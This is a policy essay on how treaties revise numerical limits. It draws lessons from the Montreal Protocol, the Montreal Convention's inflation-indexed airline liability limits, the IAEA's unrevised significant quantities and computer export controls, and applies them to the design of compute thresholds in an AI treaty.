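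The boundary between adjustment and amendment can be disputed. In 1995 the protocol limited the consumption of HCFCs but not their production. One proposal was to add production limits by amendment, but two delegates objected that the parties could make any important additions through adjustments and decisions. The Beijing Amendment, which took effect in 2002, added the limits. The parties to an AI treaty could easily have the same argument. Lowering a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would clearly be an adjustment, but extending it to the compute a model uses while answering might count as a new kind of control. The treaty could avoid years of ratification by listing, from the start, every quantity the parties might want to limit, even if some had no numerical limit yet.

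The protocol also shows that moving a number into an annex does not by itself make it easier to change. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the 2.8 per cent figure is in Article 2F and the methyl bromide schedule is in Article 2H. The annexes list the substances and their ozone-depleting potentials. The parties can change a limit in the main text by adjustment, but they must ratify an amendment to add a substance to an annex. MIRI's threshold could stay in its definitions article if the revision clause clearly covered it.

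### Who could block a new compute threshold

The voting rules from 1987 and 1990 would give very different results in an AI treaty. Suppose a treaty has 60 parties, and the United States has 60 per cent of the installed AI compute, China has 20 per cent and the other 58 states share the rest. These shares are invented for illustration. All 60 states vote, and every rule in the table requires two-thirds of them, or 40 votes.

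| Additional requirement | Fewest states that can block | United States alone | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | No | No |
| Supporters have at least half of installed compute | 1 | Can block | No |
| Majority of 10 states with large AI industries, and of the other 50 | 5 | No | No |
| Majority of a group containing only the United States and China, and of the other 58 | 1 | Can block | Can block |

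If each state had one vote, the two countries with most of the compute would together need 19 allies to block a change. Twenty-one states with hardly any AI industry could keep an outdated threshold in force, perhaps in return for aid or access to chips. It is hard to imagine either large power accepting this rule for a limit on its own companies.

The 1987 rule favours the largest owner of compute. In this example the United States could block any revision but China could not, so China would have little reason to sign. Raising the required share of compute to more than 80 per cent would give China a veto too, but it would also let the smaller states block a revision if they all voted against it.

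Voting power would also shift as countries built data centres. If the American share fell from 60 to 45 per cent, the United States would lose its veto without any change to the treaty. A state close to the veto threshold would have a reason to build more capacity, or to declare chips it had previously hidden. Declaring hidden chips would help inspectors, but building more capacity would work against a treaty meant to slow AI development. The parties would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the share of the United States or that of the host country.

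Weighting votes by consumption would have caused a different problem in the ozone treaty. As rich countries stopped using CFCs, their share of the votes would have fallen, and developing countries would have gained control of the remaining decisions. A limit on the size of training runs would not have that effect, because a country could obey it and keep all its chips.

If a change needs separate majorities, the outcome depends mostly on which states belong to the group with large AI industries. In a group of ten, the United States and China would need three others to block a change. In a group of two, either member could block a change, as under the consensus rule in MIRI's Executive Council, but the other states could block it too. In a group of three, any two could outvote the third, so the choice of the third member would be more contentious than the number itself. The treaty would need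 a test for membership, such as a minimum amount of installed compute, and a rule for states that later cross it. The Montreal Protocol similarly separates developing countries from the rest partly by their consumption of controlled substances per person.

The two largest powers would probably accept only a rule that lets each of them block a reduction in the compute threshold, and none of these rules solves that problem. The 1987 clause on cancelling the CFC cut suggests a compromise. Raising the threshold could require the consent of both the United States and China, while lowering it could require two-thirds of the parties, including at least one of the two. Neither country could then raise the threshold or block a reduction alone. Each would have to accept that the other, with enough allies, might impose a lower limit on it. A government would accept that only if it feared its rival's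 AI more than it disliked limits on its own.

### How far the comparison holds

The closest similarity between CFC production and AI training is that both involve few companies. A small number of chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Few companies can train leading AI models, and even fewer can make the chips. But each cut in a compute threshold brings in more companies and eventually individuals, whereas tighter limits in the ozone treaty did not bring in a new group of producers.

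Substitutes made the ozone limits much easier to tighten. In 1987 industry had no ready replacement for many uses of CFCs, and the ones in sight looked expensive. The parties tightened the schedule as replacements arrived over the following years. For HFCs, the Ozone Secretariat notes that substitutes already existed for many uses, though not all, when the parties met in Kigali. A substitute refrigerant does the same job with less harm. A more efficient training method also does the same job, but it doesn't reduce the harm if the danger comes from the capability itself. Because such methods need less compute to reach the same capability, the limit must fall as they improve. Smaller specialised systems could replace large general models for some commercial purposes, which would lower the economic cost of a limit, but they would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable AI for military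 reasons.

Money also made agreement easier. The ozone fund pays developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and many of them tied their support for the 2007 adjustment to this funding. For 2024 to 2026, the parties gave the fund $965 million. The expert panel estimated the need for the next three years at between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion, but in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from the previous period. An AI treaty could offer poorer states something similar, such as access to approved models. The United States and China have much more to lose from a training limit, and a fund of this size would not compensate them.

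The science gave the parties a common basis for negotiation, although it was never certain. The ozone-depleting potential of a chemical is roughly constant, so more research narrows the estimate, but algorithmic efficiency changes while researchers measure it, and their estimates of its growth differ widely. An assessment every four years would be too slow, because efficiency growing threefold a year would increase 81-fold between reports. A panel on compute would have to report at least yearly. The ozone treaty's technology panel has 19 members and more than 150 volunteer experts, and it already finds its workload difficult. Many of the people best able to serve on a compute panel also work for the companies that the thresholds would limit.

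Scientists can also check Montreal Protocol parties' reports against atmospheric measurements. In 2026 the parties were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions could account for. The measurements show that the reports are missing something, but not who is responsible. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so states might refuse to lower a threshold because they can't tell whether others are obeying the current one.

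A state that rejects an ozone adjustment has a reason not to leave the treaty, which bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had used that penalty. Members of an AI treaty could deny advanced chips to a state that left. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but less so to one that could make its own chips or had already stockpiled many.

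By 1990 the ozone parties had also agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and later meetings argued mainly about how quickly to do it. A compute threshold has no such endpoint, and states that disagreed about its purpose would choose different numbers even if they agreed on all the evidence. They would also have to revise the threshold much more often. The ozone parties needed only seven rounds of adjustments in 28 years, with gaps of eight years before the 2007 round and eleven before the 2018 round.

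## Air passenger compensation limits: a treaty number tied to an index

The 1999 Montreal Convention, which is unrelated to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, governs what airlines owe passengers for injury, delay and lost baggage. Its limits rise with consumer prices, by a formula, unless a majority of the parties object, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty have to agree on each new limit at a meeting. States adopted the formula after inflation had eroded the old limits for seventy years and most attempts to raise them had failed.

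### Seventy years of a frozen limit

The 1929 Warsaw Convention capped an airline's liability for a passenger's death or injury at 125,000 francs, except in cases of serious misconduct. The franc was a unit of account worth 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure. At the later official gold price of $35 an ounce, the cap came to about $8,300. Kreindler's *The Hague Protocol*, a law firm's short history, explains that governments wanted to protect a young industry from being ruined by a crash. By the 1950s airlines were much richer and the limit looked too low.

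The Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled the compensation limit to 250,000 francs, or about $16,600. The protocol took effect in 1963, but only among the states that had ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2003. By 1999 US consumer prices were about six times as high as in 1955, so $16,600 had lost more than 80 per cent of its value.

States tried a much larger increase in Guatemala City. The *Protocol to Amend the Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules* (1971) set the limit at 1.5 million francs (about $100,000 at the time) and included an early form of automatic revision. The limit would rise by 187,500 francs in the fifth year and again in the tenth, unless two-thirds of the parties voting at a conference decided otherwise. The conference could not choose a larger rise, even unanimously. Had the protocol taken effect at once, the two rises would have increased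 the limit by 25 per cent in a decade when US consumer prices more than doubled.

The Guatemala City Protocol never took effect. It needed 30 ratifications, and five of the ratifying states had to account for at least 40 per cent of international scheduled air traffic in 1970, which was hard to reach without the United States. Additional Protocol No. 3 (1975) revised the Guatemala City text, but in 1983 the US Senate voted 50 to 42 in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and that protocol never took effect either. Another protocol from 1975 only restated the Hague limit in a new currency unit. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that keeps these treaties' records, it took effect on 15 February 1996, more than twenty years after states signed it.

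Governments needed a new unit because they had given up the official gold price in the 1970s, and courts disagreed about whether to convert francs at the last official price or the market price. At gold's peak of about $850 an ounce in January 1980, the 1929 limit would have been worth about $200,000. A treaty that ties a number to an outside measure therefore needs a rule for what happens if the measure disappears.

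Meanwhile, airlines and governments worked around the limit. The Warsaw Convention let an airline promise its passengers more than the treaty required. In November 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the convention. It withdrew the notice the following May, after airlines serving the country accepted a limit of $75,000. Japanese airlines gave up their limits for death and injury in 1992. Three years later the airlines' trade association, IATA, drew up an agreement under which many others did the same. Holding's *Appendix L* lists the old limits for death and injury as waived under that agreement.

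A compute threshold would be harder to fix this way. An airline that offered higher compensation mainly paid more for insurance, but a company that chose to train below the legal limit would fall behind rivals that trained up to it.

### How Article 24 revises the limits

The 1999 convention states its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit the International Monetary Fund defines as a basket of currencies. An airline can't avoid liability for the first 100,000 SDRs of damages for a passenger's death or injury. It can avoid liability for damages above that amount by proving that it was not at fault. Lower limits cap its liability for delay, baggage and cargo.

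Article 24, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004), requires ICAO to review all these figures every five years. ICAO calculates total inflation since the last revision from a weighted average of yearly consumer price changes in the economies whose currencies are in the SDR basket. If the total exceeds 10 per cent, ICAO notifies the parties of new limits, which take effect for all of them six months later. A majority of the parties can stop the revision by registering disapproval within the first three months, and ICAO must then refer it to a meeting. One-third of the parties can also ask for an early review once inflation since the last revision has passed 30 per cent.

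IATA's *Montreal Convention* (2024) reproduces ICAO's calculation for the latest revision. In 2022, for example, prices rose 8.0 per cent in the United States, 8.4 in the euro area, 2.5 in Japan, 9.1 in the United Kingdom and 2.0 in China:

0.43 × 8.0 + 0.29 × 8.4 + 0.08 × 2.5 + 0.07 × 9.1 + 0.12 × 2.0 = 7.0 per cent

With prices in 2018 set at 100, the same calculation for each year gives 101.6 for 2019, then 102.6, 105.7, 113.2 and finally 117.9 for 2023. The inflation factor was therefore 17.9 per cent, and the new limit was

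128,821 × 1.179 = 151,880 SDRs

or about $200,000. The table lists all four reviews, with the 2009 figure from ICAO's *2019 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2019).

| Review | Increase | Limit for death or injury | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | – | 100,000 SDRs | 2003 |
| First | 13.1% | 113,100 SDRs | 30 December 2009 |
| Second, 2014 | None | 113,100 SDRs | – |
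| Third | 13.9% | 128,821 SDRs | 28 December 2019 |
| Fourth | 17.9% | 151,880 SDRs | 28 December 2024 |

The 2014 review led to no increase, but the inflation it found counted toward later reviews because Article 24 measures inflation from the last revision rather than the last review. Small changes therefore add up until the total is large enough to trigger a revision.

ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) gives the number of parties as 140, so about 70 governments would have had to object to stop the latest revision. ICAO's letter *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024) confirmed in October that this had not happened and asked states to update their own laws where necessary. In Britain, the *Carriage by Air Act 1961* already allowed the government to certify revised limits by an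 Order in Council, without a new act of Parliament.

The formula has succeeded where the protocols failed, but the subject was easy because airlines insure against these claims and many had already promised to pay more than the old limits. Nobody has tested a majority-objection rule on a number that a great power considers vital to its security.

### An index clause for compute

Inflation makes a fixed sum of money worth less, so the air limits have to rise, whereas a compute limit meant to hold capability steady has to fall. For a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP, an index clause might contain these rules:

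1. The base year is 2027, when the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.
2. The efficiency factor is the compute that the best base-year method needs to reach a set score on the treaty's tests, divided by the compute that the best current method needs to reach the same score. The set score is what the base-year method achieves with 10^24 FLOP.
3. A technical body calculates the factor every six months and publishes its reasoning.
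4. If the factor has grown by more than 25 per cent since the last revision, the body divides the threshold by that growth. Smaller changes carry over.
5. No single revision may divide the threshold by more than three. Any excess carries over to the next review.
6. The new threshold binds every party 60 days after notice, unless a majority object within 30 days. If they do, the conference of the parties decides.

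If the factor is 1.8 at the first review, the threshold falls to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the factor has risen to 2.1 by the second review, an increase of only 17 per cent, the threshold stays the same. If it reaches 3.0 by the third, 1.67 times its level at the last revision, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Article 24's timetable would be far too slow for a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by 17.9 per cent in less than eight weeks, while prices took five years to rise that much. The 60 days' notice alone would leave the new threshold about 20 per cent too high on the day it took effect.

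The cap in rule 5 limits the damage from a faulty measurement and gives companies some warning, but it also delays the response to a real jump in efficiency. If efficiency grew 60-fold in a year, two capped revisions would lower the threshold only ninefold, leaving it almost seven times too high. A 1996 treaty on shipowners' liability similarly caps increases at 6 per cent a year, compounded, which is so tight that it would make a compute index useless.

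Rule 6 would probably cause the most trouble in negotiations. In a treaty with 60 parties, 31 would have to object to block a revision, so the United States and China could not block one by themselves. Giving each of them the right to block a revision would restore the veto in MIRI's draft, though with a clear deadline for using it.

### Whether anyone could calculate the index

National statistics offices publish consumer prices every month using methods settled over decades, and governments use the results to adjust pensions and taxes. Economists do argue about them, and in 1996 a commission appointed by a US Senate committee concluded that the American index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Correcting an error of that size would have lowered the 2024 inflation factor from 17.9 to about 15 per cent, which would still have been enough for a revision.

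Disagreements about algorithmic efficiency are much larger. After two years, a technical body that accepted a 2.1-fold yearly gain would set the threshold at 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one that accepted a sixfold gain would set it at 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Both rates come from serious published work. The choice of capability measure also matters. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on only three of its four measures, so a government that wanted a slower index could argue for using the fourth.

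Careful drafting can settle some of this in advance. Ho and colleagues distinguish between reaching the same capability with less compute and reaching greater capability with the same compute. Rule 2 uses the first measure and always compares new methods with the best one from the base year. This fixes the baseline, a choice that Gundlach and colleagues found very important.

The parties could still argue about how good the old method was, because researchers may find better settings for it years later. Gundlach and colleagues note that one older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) long seemed much worse than its successor for training transformers, until other researchers nearly closed the gap by choosing the right settings. A government that wanted a looser limit could pay engineers to tune the base-year method in the same way, and each success would shrink the measured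 gain.

The technical body could not list new techniques and multiply their separate gains either. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the improvements they had tested, the product was 21.7, but a model that combined all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. An index built by multiplication would have set the threshold at just over a third of the level that the combined gain justified.

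The best current methods are also company secrets. Kaplan acknowledges that AI companies rarely share measurements of their pre-training progress, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI took those measurements on text from its own codebase. A rival government therefore can't simply repeat them.

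Even an evaluator that a company lets in may get an imprecise answer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR's researchers considered most informative, and inspectors from a rival state would probably see less.

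Airlines have little influence over consumer prices, but AI companies could manipulate the test results that determined their own limit, for example under Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal. A limit based on perplexity has the same weakness. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

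### Repairing the clause

One fix is for the technical body to publish a range. The threshold would fall automatically by the low estimate, and the conference could vote to cut it further, by as much as the high estimate. With yearly rates of 2.1 and six, the first review would cut the limit from 10^24 to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP and allow the parties to lower it to 4.1 × 10^23. Scientists who disagree about the best estimate may still agree on a range, but governments would then fight over its lower end. The full range that Ho and colleagues reported for their benchmark estimate started at no gain, and a clause tied to that figure would never change the threshold.

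Another option is to copy the Guatemala City protocol and use a fixed step. The threshold might fall to a third of its level every year, with a correction every second year once better evidence was available. The step would have to be a ratio, because subtracting 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year from a threshold of 10^24 would take it below zero in the fourth year. A fixed step needs no secret data, and companies could plan for it years ahead.

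It would also be wrong whenever progress sped up or slowed down. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years, and the correction would come too late for any dangerous model trained in the meantime. If efficiency grew only 2.1-fold, the threshold would be about half what it should be, which would delay some research, but the parties could raise it again. Because the first error is more harmful, negotiators who want to prevent dangerous models should choose a step somewhat larger than their best estimate of efficiency growth.

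The most accurate fix is probably for the treaty body to train models itself. Each time, it would use the newest methods to train larger and larger models until one reached the set score, then record the compute used. It would not have to train anything more capable than the treaty already allows.

Researchers already do something like this on a small scale. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis by METR, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using a fixed data set and eight H100s. Entrants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The fixed target and open code make each result easy to check. The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so a treaty body would have to change the scoring.

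Patel and Han came closer to what a treaty would need by combining training recipes and data sets from different years. Because the training data varied, they could not compare the models by loss, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks and repeated some runs to reduce noise. In their results, the rules for such runs make a large difference to the threshold. An index that counted only better recipes would have lowered a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2019 to 2.7 × 10^23 by 2025, while one that also counted better data would have lowered it to about 2.3 × 10^22.

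Their largest runs would cost only about $12.50 each at the rental price used earlier. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, while some algorithms show the opposite pattern. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A treaty body that tested this design only at the small scale would hardly change the threshold. The body should therefore run its tests near the threshold. Even twenty runs of 10^24 FLOP a year would cost only about $25 million.

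The index would face bigger obstacles than money. The treaty body would know only the methods researchers had published or companies had disclosed, so its index would lag behind the best private work. If the treaty forced companies to disclose everything, the body would hold the most valuable secrets in the industry and become an obvious target for spies. Its staff would also be looking for more efficient training methods, which is the research that MIRI's draft would ban everywhere else.

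A fixed yearly step, corrected by reference runs, seems the best of these options. The threshold would keep falling while experts argued over the runs, and only the correction would be delayed. A government that thought the threshold was falling too fast would have to persuade a majority to stop the yearly step.

Indexing is easier for a threshold meant to cover the leading models. The parties could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest declared training run, which inspectors can check from chip records without measuring efficiency. Without a cap, though, one company could change the threshold for everyone. A single run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times the previous record, would raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and release developers whose largest runs fall between those two figures from their duties.

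## The IAEA's significant quantities: a threshold left unrevised

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It plans these inspections around a few fixed amounts of plutonium and uranium. The Agency can change the amounts without a treaty amendment or ratification, but they are not adjusted automatically by a formula, unlike airline compensation. It has used the same figures since 1977, and critics have argued for more than thirty years that they are several times too high.

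### What a significant quantity governs

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which, in the IAEA's view, somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The amount includes an allowance for unavoidable processing losses. The table combines the current amounts from the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) with the standard target times for detection from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

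| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is still in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if it is still in used reactor fuel |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

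The last row has a larger amount and a longer time because a state would have to enrich this uranium further before it could use it in a weapon.

The Agency's inspection goal has a quantity part and a timeliness part. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, explains that for the quantity part, inspectors do enough work to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year. For the timeliness part, they check periodically during the year that nobody has removed a large amount at once. In practice the Agency emphasizes the quantity part more.

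A lower significant quantity means more work for inspectors. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing if a significant quantity is missing. They test containers at random, and finding one empty container is enough to reveal the loss. If the significant quantity is 8 kg, they need to test about 250 containers, because the probability that a sample of a quarter misses all eight empty ones is only 0.75^8, or 10 per cent. At 4 kg they need to test about 440, and at 1 kg they need to test 900.

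### Provisional figures from 1977

The Agency's inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follow a model agreement from the early 1970s. Paragraph 28 of that agreement sets the objective as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but gives no figure. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s traces the 8 kg and 25 kg figures to a United Nations report of October 1967, published before the treaty existed.

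A standing group of technical advisers had the task of defining the term. According to Cochran, they worked on it for several years and in 1977 recommended the figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on that basis and presented them to its Board of Governors. In the booklet, the IAEA said it would use the figures until it had developed better ones. It also acknowledged that choosing such figures required policy judgment as well as physics.

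The Agency published its first safeguards glossary in 1980 and new editions in 1987, 2001 and 2022. The latest edition describes the provisional figures, now almost fifty years old, as "currently in use". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) still treated them as current in December 2025.

### Changing the figure without changing a treaty

The Agency can adopt a new figure for a significant quantity without renegotiating safeguards agreements, because the figures appear in a glossary with no legal status, not in the agreements themselves. The 35-member Board of Governors can decide most questions by simple majority, so no single state has a veto. By contrast, an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International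 Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), judged that this procedure made the treaty extremely difficult to strengthen.

The model agreement does, however, fix limits on how much routine inspection each plant must accept. A plant with no more than 5 kg of plutonium has to accept only one routine inspection a year. If the Agency lowered the significant quantity to 1 kg, such a plant could hold five significant quantities, but inspectors would still have no right to a second routine visit. They could ask for a special inspection only if they had grounds for one. A compute treaty could run into the same problem if its main text limited the number of inspections in each country. Lowering the threshold in the annex would then give inspectors more training runs to check without allowing them more visits.

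### The proposal for an eightfold cut

In August 1994, after German police seized smuggled nuclear material, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the Agency to lower its figures about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called the existing values technically indefensible. They argued that knowledge once confined to the nuclear powers had become public, so the Agency could no longer assume that a country's first weapon would need that much material. Because a government could also collect material from several plants, they thought the figure should be well below the minimum needed for a weapon.

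In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Cochran and Paine reprinted, the Agency's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged that the Agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but said that the member states set the benchmarks. The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing adviser to the US government, told the *New York Times* that the plutonium figure should fall to 4 kg at most. The US Department of Energy had recently lowered its own estimate for a small weapon to 4 kg, which Moore gives as the department's equivalent of the significant quantity. Moore attributes the difference from the Agency's figure to assumptions about the adversary. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, strongly opposed a lower standard because it wasn't clear that terrorist groups could manage with less material. Several experts agreed that 8 kg was too high, but they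 disagreed about what should replace it.

Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, replied formally on 13 September 1994 that the Agency had reviewed the figures repeatedly. Each time it had considered the amount and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had found too little justification for a change. Pellaud added that inspectors always have some chance of detecting a smaller diversion. In the example of the store, a sample of 250 containers, chosen to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, has a 68 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg and a 25 per cent chance for 1 kg. Pellaud was right that a smaller diversion would still be risky, but if 1 kg is the amount that matters, the chance of detection is far below 90 per cent.

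The Agency was still using this defence in 2021. Its head of media, Fredrik Dahl, argued in Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* that its inspection methods could detect diversions of less than one significant quantity, helped by the Additional Protocol in states that had accepted it. This agreement, which the Agency introduced in 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access. Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, countered that Iran had not joined it. He wanted the Agency to cut the significant quantities by more than half and inspect at least twice as often.

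Pellaud and Dahl both treat the significant quantity as a planning value, consistent with the 1977 advice. Moore also warns against reading it as the least material that a weapon needs. An inaccurate figure is easier to defend as a planning value, but the figure still matters because it helps determine how many containers inspectors test.

### Why the figure stayed the same

Cost is the best-documented reason, since the Agency's own officials gave it. Pellaud's letter listed it among the factors in each review. Kyd warned that the Agency's $68 million annual inspection spending could easily double if it had to account for smaller losses, and said cost was part of the reason member states preferred the higher figures. Moore estimates that lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. This is only a rule of thumb, because the timing of inspections also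 depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. In the store example, the same change would require about 75 per cent more tests.

Member states had also held the Agency's budget to almost no real growth since 1985, even as more plants came under inspection. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority on the Board, so a simple majority could lower the significant quantity without being able to fund the extra inspections.

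Some plants could not meet even the existing goal. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a 1990 estimate for the large plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to separate plutonium from used fuel. The estimate multiplied about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year by a measurement error of 1 per cent, and then by 3.29, a factor that keeps both false alarms and missed losses to 5 per cent. The result was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. A smaller loss could be hard to distinguish from measurement error, although inspectors also use cameras and seals. For such plants the Agency had adopted a working goal that was looser than the official one and based on what its instruments could detect, but it had apparently dropped this goal by 1991.

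A lower figure would also have created work for smaller plants. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel factory where 15 kg of plutonium a year collects inside the equipment, an amount the operator can measure only to within 10 per cent. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year and reaches about 8 kg after five years. With a significant quantity of 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed the limit in the first year, and the factory would have to close for cleaning far more often. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that separated plutonium, said that the 1994 proposal would require refitting every facility and that its "hidden agenda" was to shut down the industry. The industry therefore had reason to resist a change, but this evidence does not show that its resistance decided the outcome.

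The evidence that equal treatment played a part is more circumstantial. The Agency's statute does not allow it to discriminate between member states, so it could hardly apply a stricter figure only to countries it distrusted. In the mid-1990s, almost half its inspection spending went on Germany, Japan and Canada, which had large nuclear industries but which few people suspected of cheating. A lower figure for everyone would have added much work there. Neither Kyd nor Pellaud gave this as a reason in 1994. Since the early 2000s, the Agency has increasingly adapted its inspections to factors such as each country's nuclear facilities and cooperation with inspectors, without changing the significant quantities.

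Officials may have kept the old figures to avoid reopening other questions. This is plausible, but it is conjecture and has the least evidence behind it. Pellaud described the significant quantity, the chance of detection and the target times as interrelated. Cochran notes that much lower quantities could also change the Agency's estimates of how quickly a state could make weapon components. Cochran already disputes the one-month target as longer than a state would need to make those components, yet too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the work. A debate about one number could therefore easily have spread to the others.

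The Agency may also have had more urgent work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and a lower significant quantity at declared plants would have done little to reveal it. In his letter, Pellaud promised a study of new figures alongside measures for finding undeclared activities. Those measures led to the Additional Protocol, but the significant quantities stayed the same. Lyman argues that the search for secret sites should not keep the Agency from improving its accounting at known ones, where large amounts of plutonium had gone unexplained for years.

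### Inertia and a compute threshold

Under MIRI's consensus rule, the United States or China can block any revision of a compute threshold. The IAEA's figures went unrevised without a veto from any government. When one state blocks a change, the others know whom to persuade and can offer it something in return. Inertia spread across a budget committee, an inspectorate and more than a hundred member states is much harder to overcome. Majority voting, the usual remedy for a veto, would not have helped, because the IAEA's Board could already decide by majority.

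The same could happen to a compute threshold. Each reduction would give inspectors more training runs to check, some in small facilities that are hard to find. A body that both set the threshold and inspected on a fixed budget would have a reason to keep the threshold high enough to manage the work. This is a risk for proposals that leave the number to experts, such as the panel suggested by Al Ramiah and colleagues or the safety institutes suggested by Scholefield and colleagues. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring developers to pay a fee for each run they report, so that a lower threshold would bring in more money as well as more work. The fee would have to be small for small runs, because a large one would discourage developers from reporting them.

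Somebody also has to be responsible for revising the threshold. A duty to review it on a fixed date would help, but Pellaud's letter suggests that this might not be enough, since the Agency had reviewed its figures repeatedly and kept them each time. Its reviewers asked whether a change was sufficiently justified, which favoured the existing figures whenever the evidence was mixed. A compute treaty could instead require the technical body to lower the threshold unless it can show that the current number still serves its purpose.

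An outdated compute threshold would do more harm than an outdated significant quantity. A state that diverts 2 kg of plutonium to a weapon breaks its obligations even though the amount is below the IAEA's figure, which affects only the chance that inspectors notice. A compute threshold, by contrast, usually determines which training runs are legal. If a ban stays at 10^24 FLOP after 10^23 has become dangerous, a developer can train a dangerous model openly, and inspectors who find it may have no power to stop the run. The IAEA can partly make up for an old figure by inspecting more carefully, but a compute inspectorate could not unless the treaty gave it powers below the threshold.

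The physics of nuclear material also doesn't change. Knowledge of how to use it may spread, but the dispute over the 8 kg figure is much the same as in 1994, and the critics' largest proposed correction is still about eightfold. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold will be off by a factor of eight in less than two years. The IAEA could leave its figures unchanged for decades without the error growing nearly that fast. A compute body would have new test results each year, which would make it harder to claim that nothing had changed. But each time it lowered the threshold, it would also have to win the argument over inspection costs, which advocates of a lower significant quantity have never won.

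## Computer export controls: performance thresholds overtaken by hardware

The United States and its partners have revised their thresholds for restricting exports of fast computers many times since the early 1990s because ordinary machines kept overtaking them, whereas the IAEA could leave its figures unchanged for decades. These export controls are the longest record of governments setting numerical limits on computing.

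An export threshold determines which computers a company needs a licence to sell to certain countries. Unlike a treaty cap on training, it doesn't limit what people do with computers in their own country. Officials raised most of these thresholds over time because they wanted to stop controlling machines that anyone could buy, whereas a cap meant to hold AI capability steady would have to fall.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

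Until 2006, officials rated the speed of computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations per second, a tiny fraction of the speed of one H100.

In the early 1990s the US government defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more. According to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), companies could export only machines of up to 12.5 MTOPS without restriction. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in February of that year. A Bureau official told Congress in late 1997 that hardware had soon overtaken the 1994 limits as well, and that many if not most personal computers by then exceeded 195 MTOPS.

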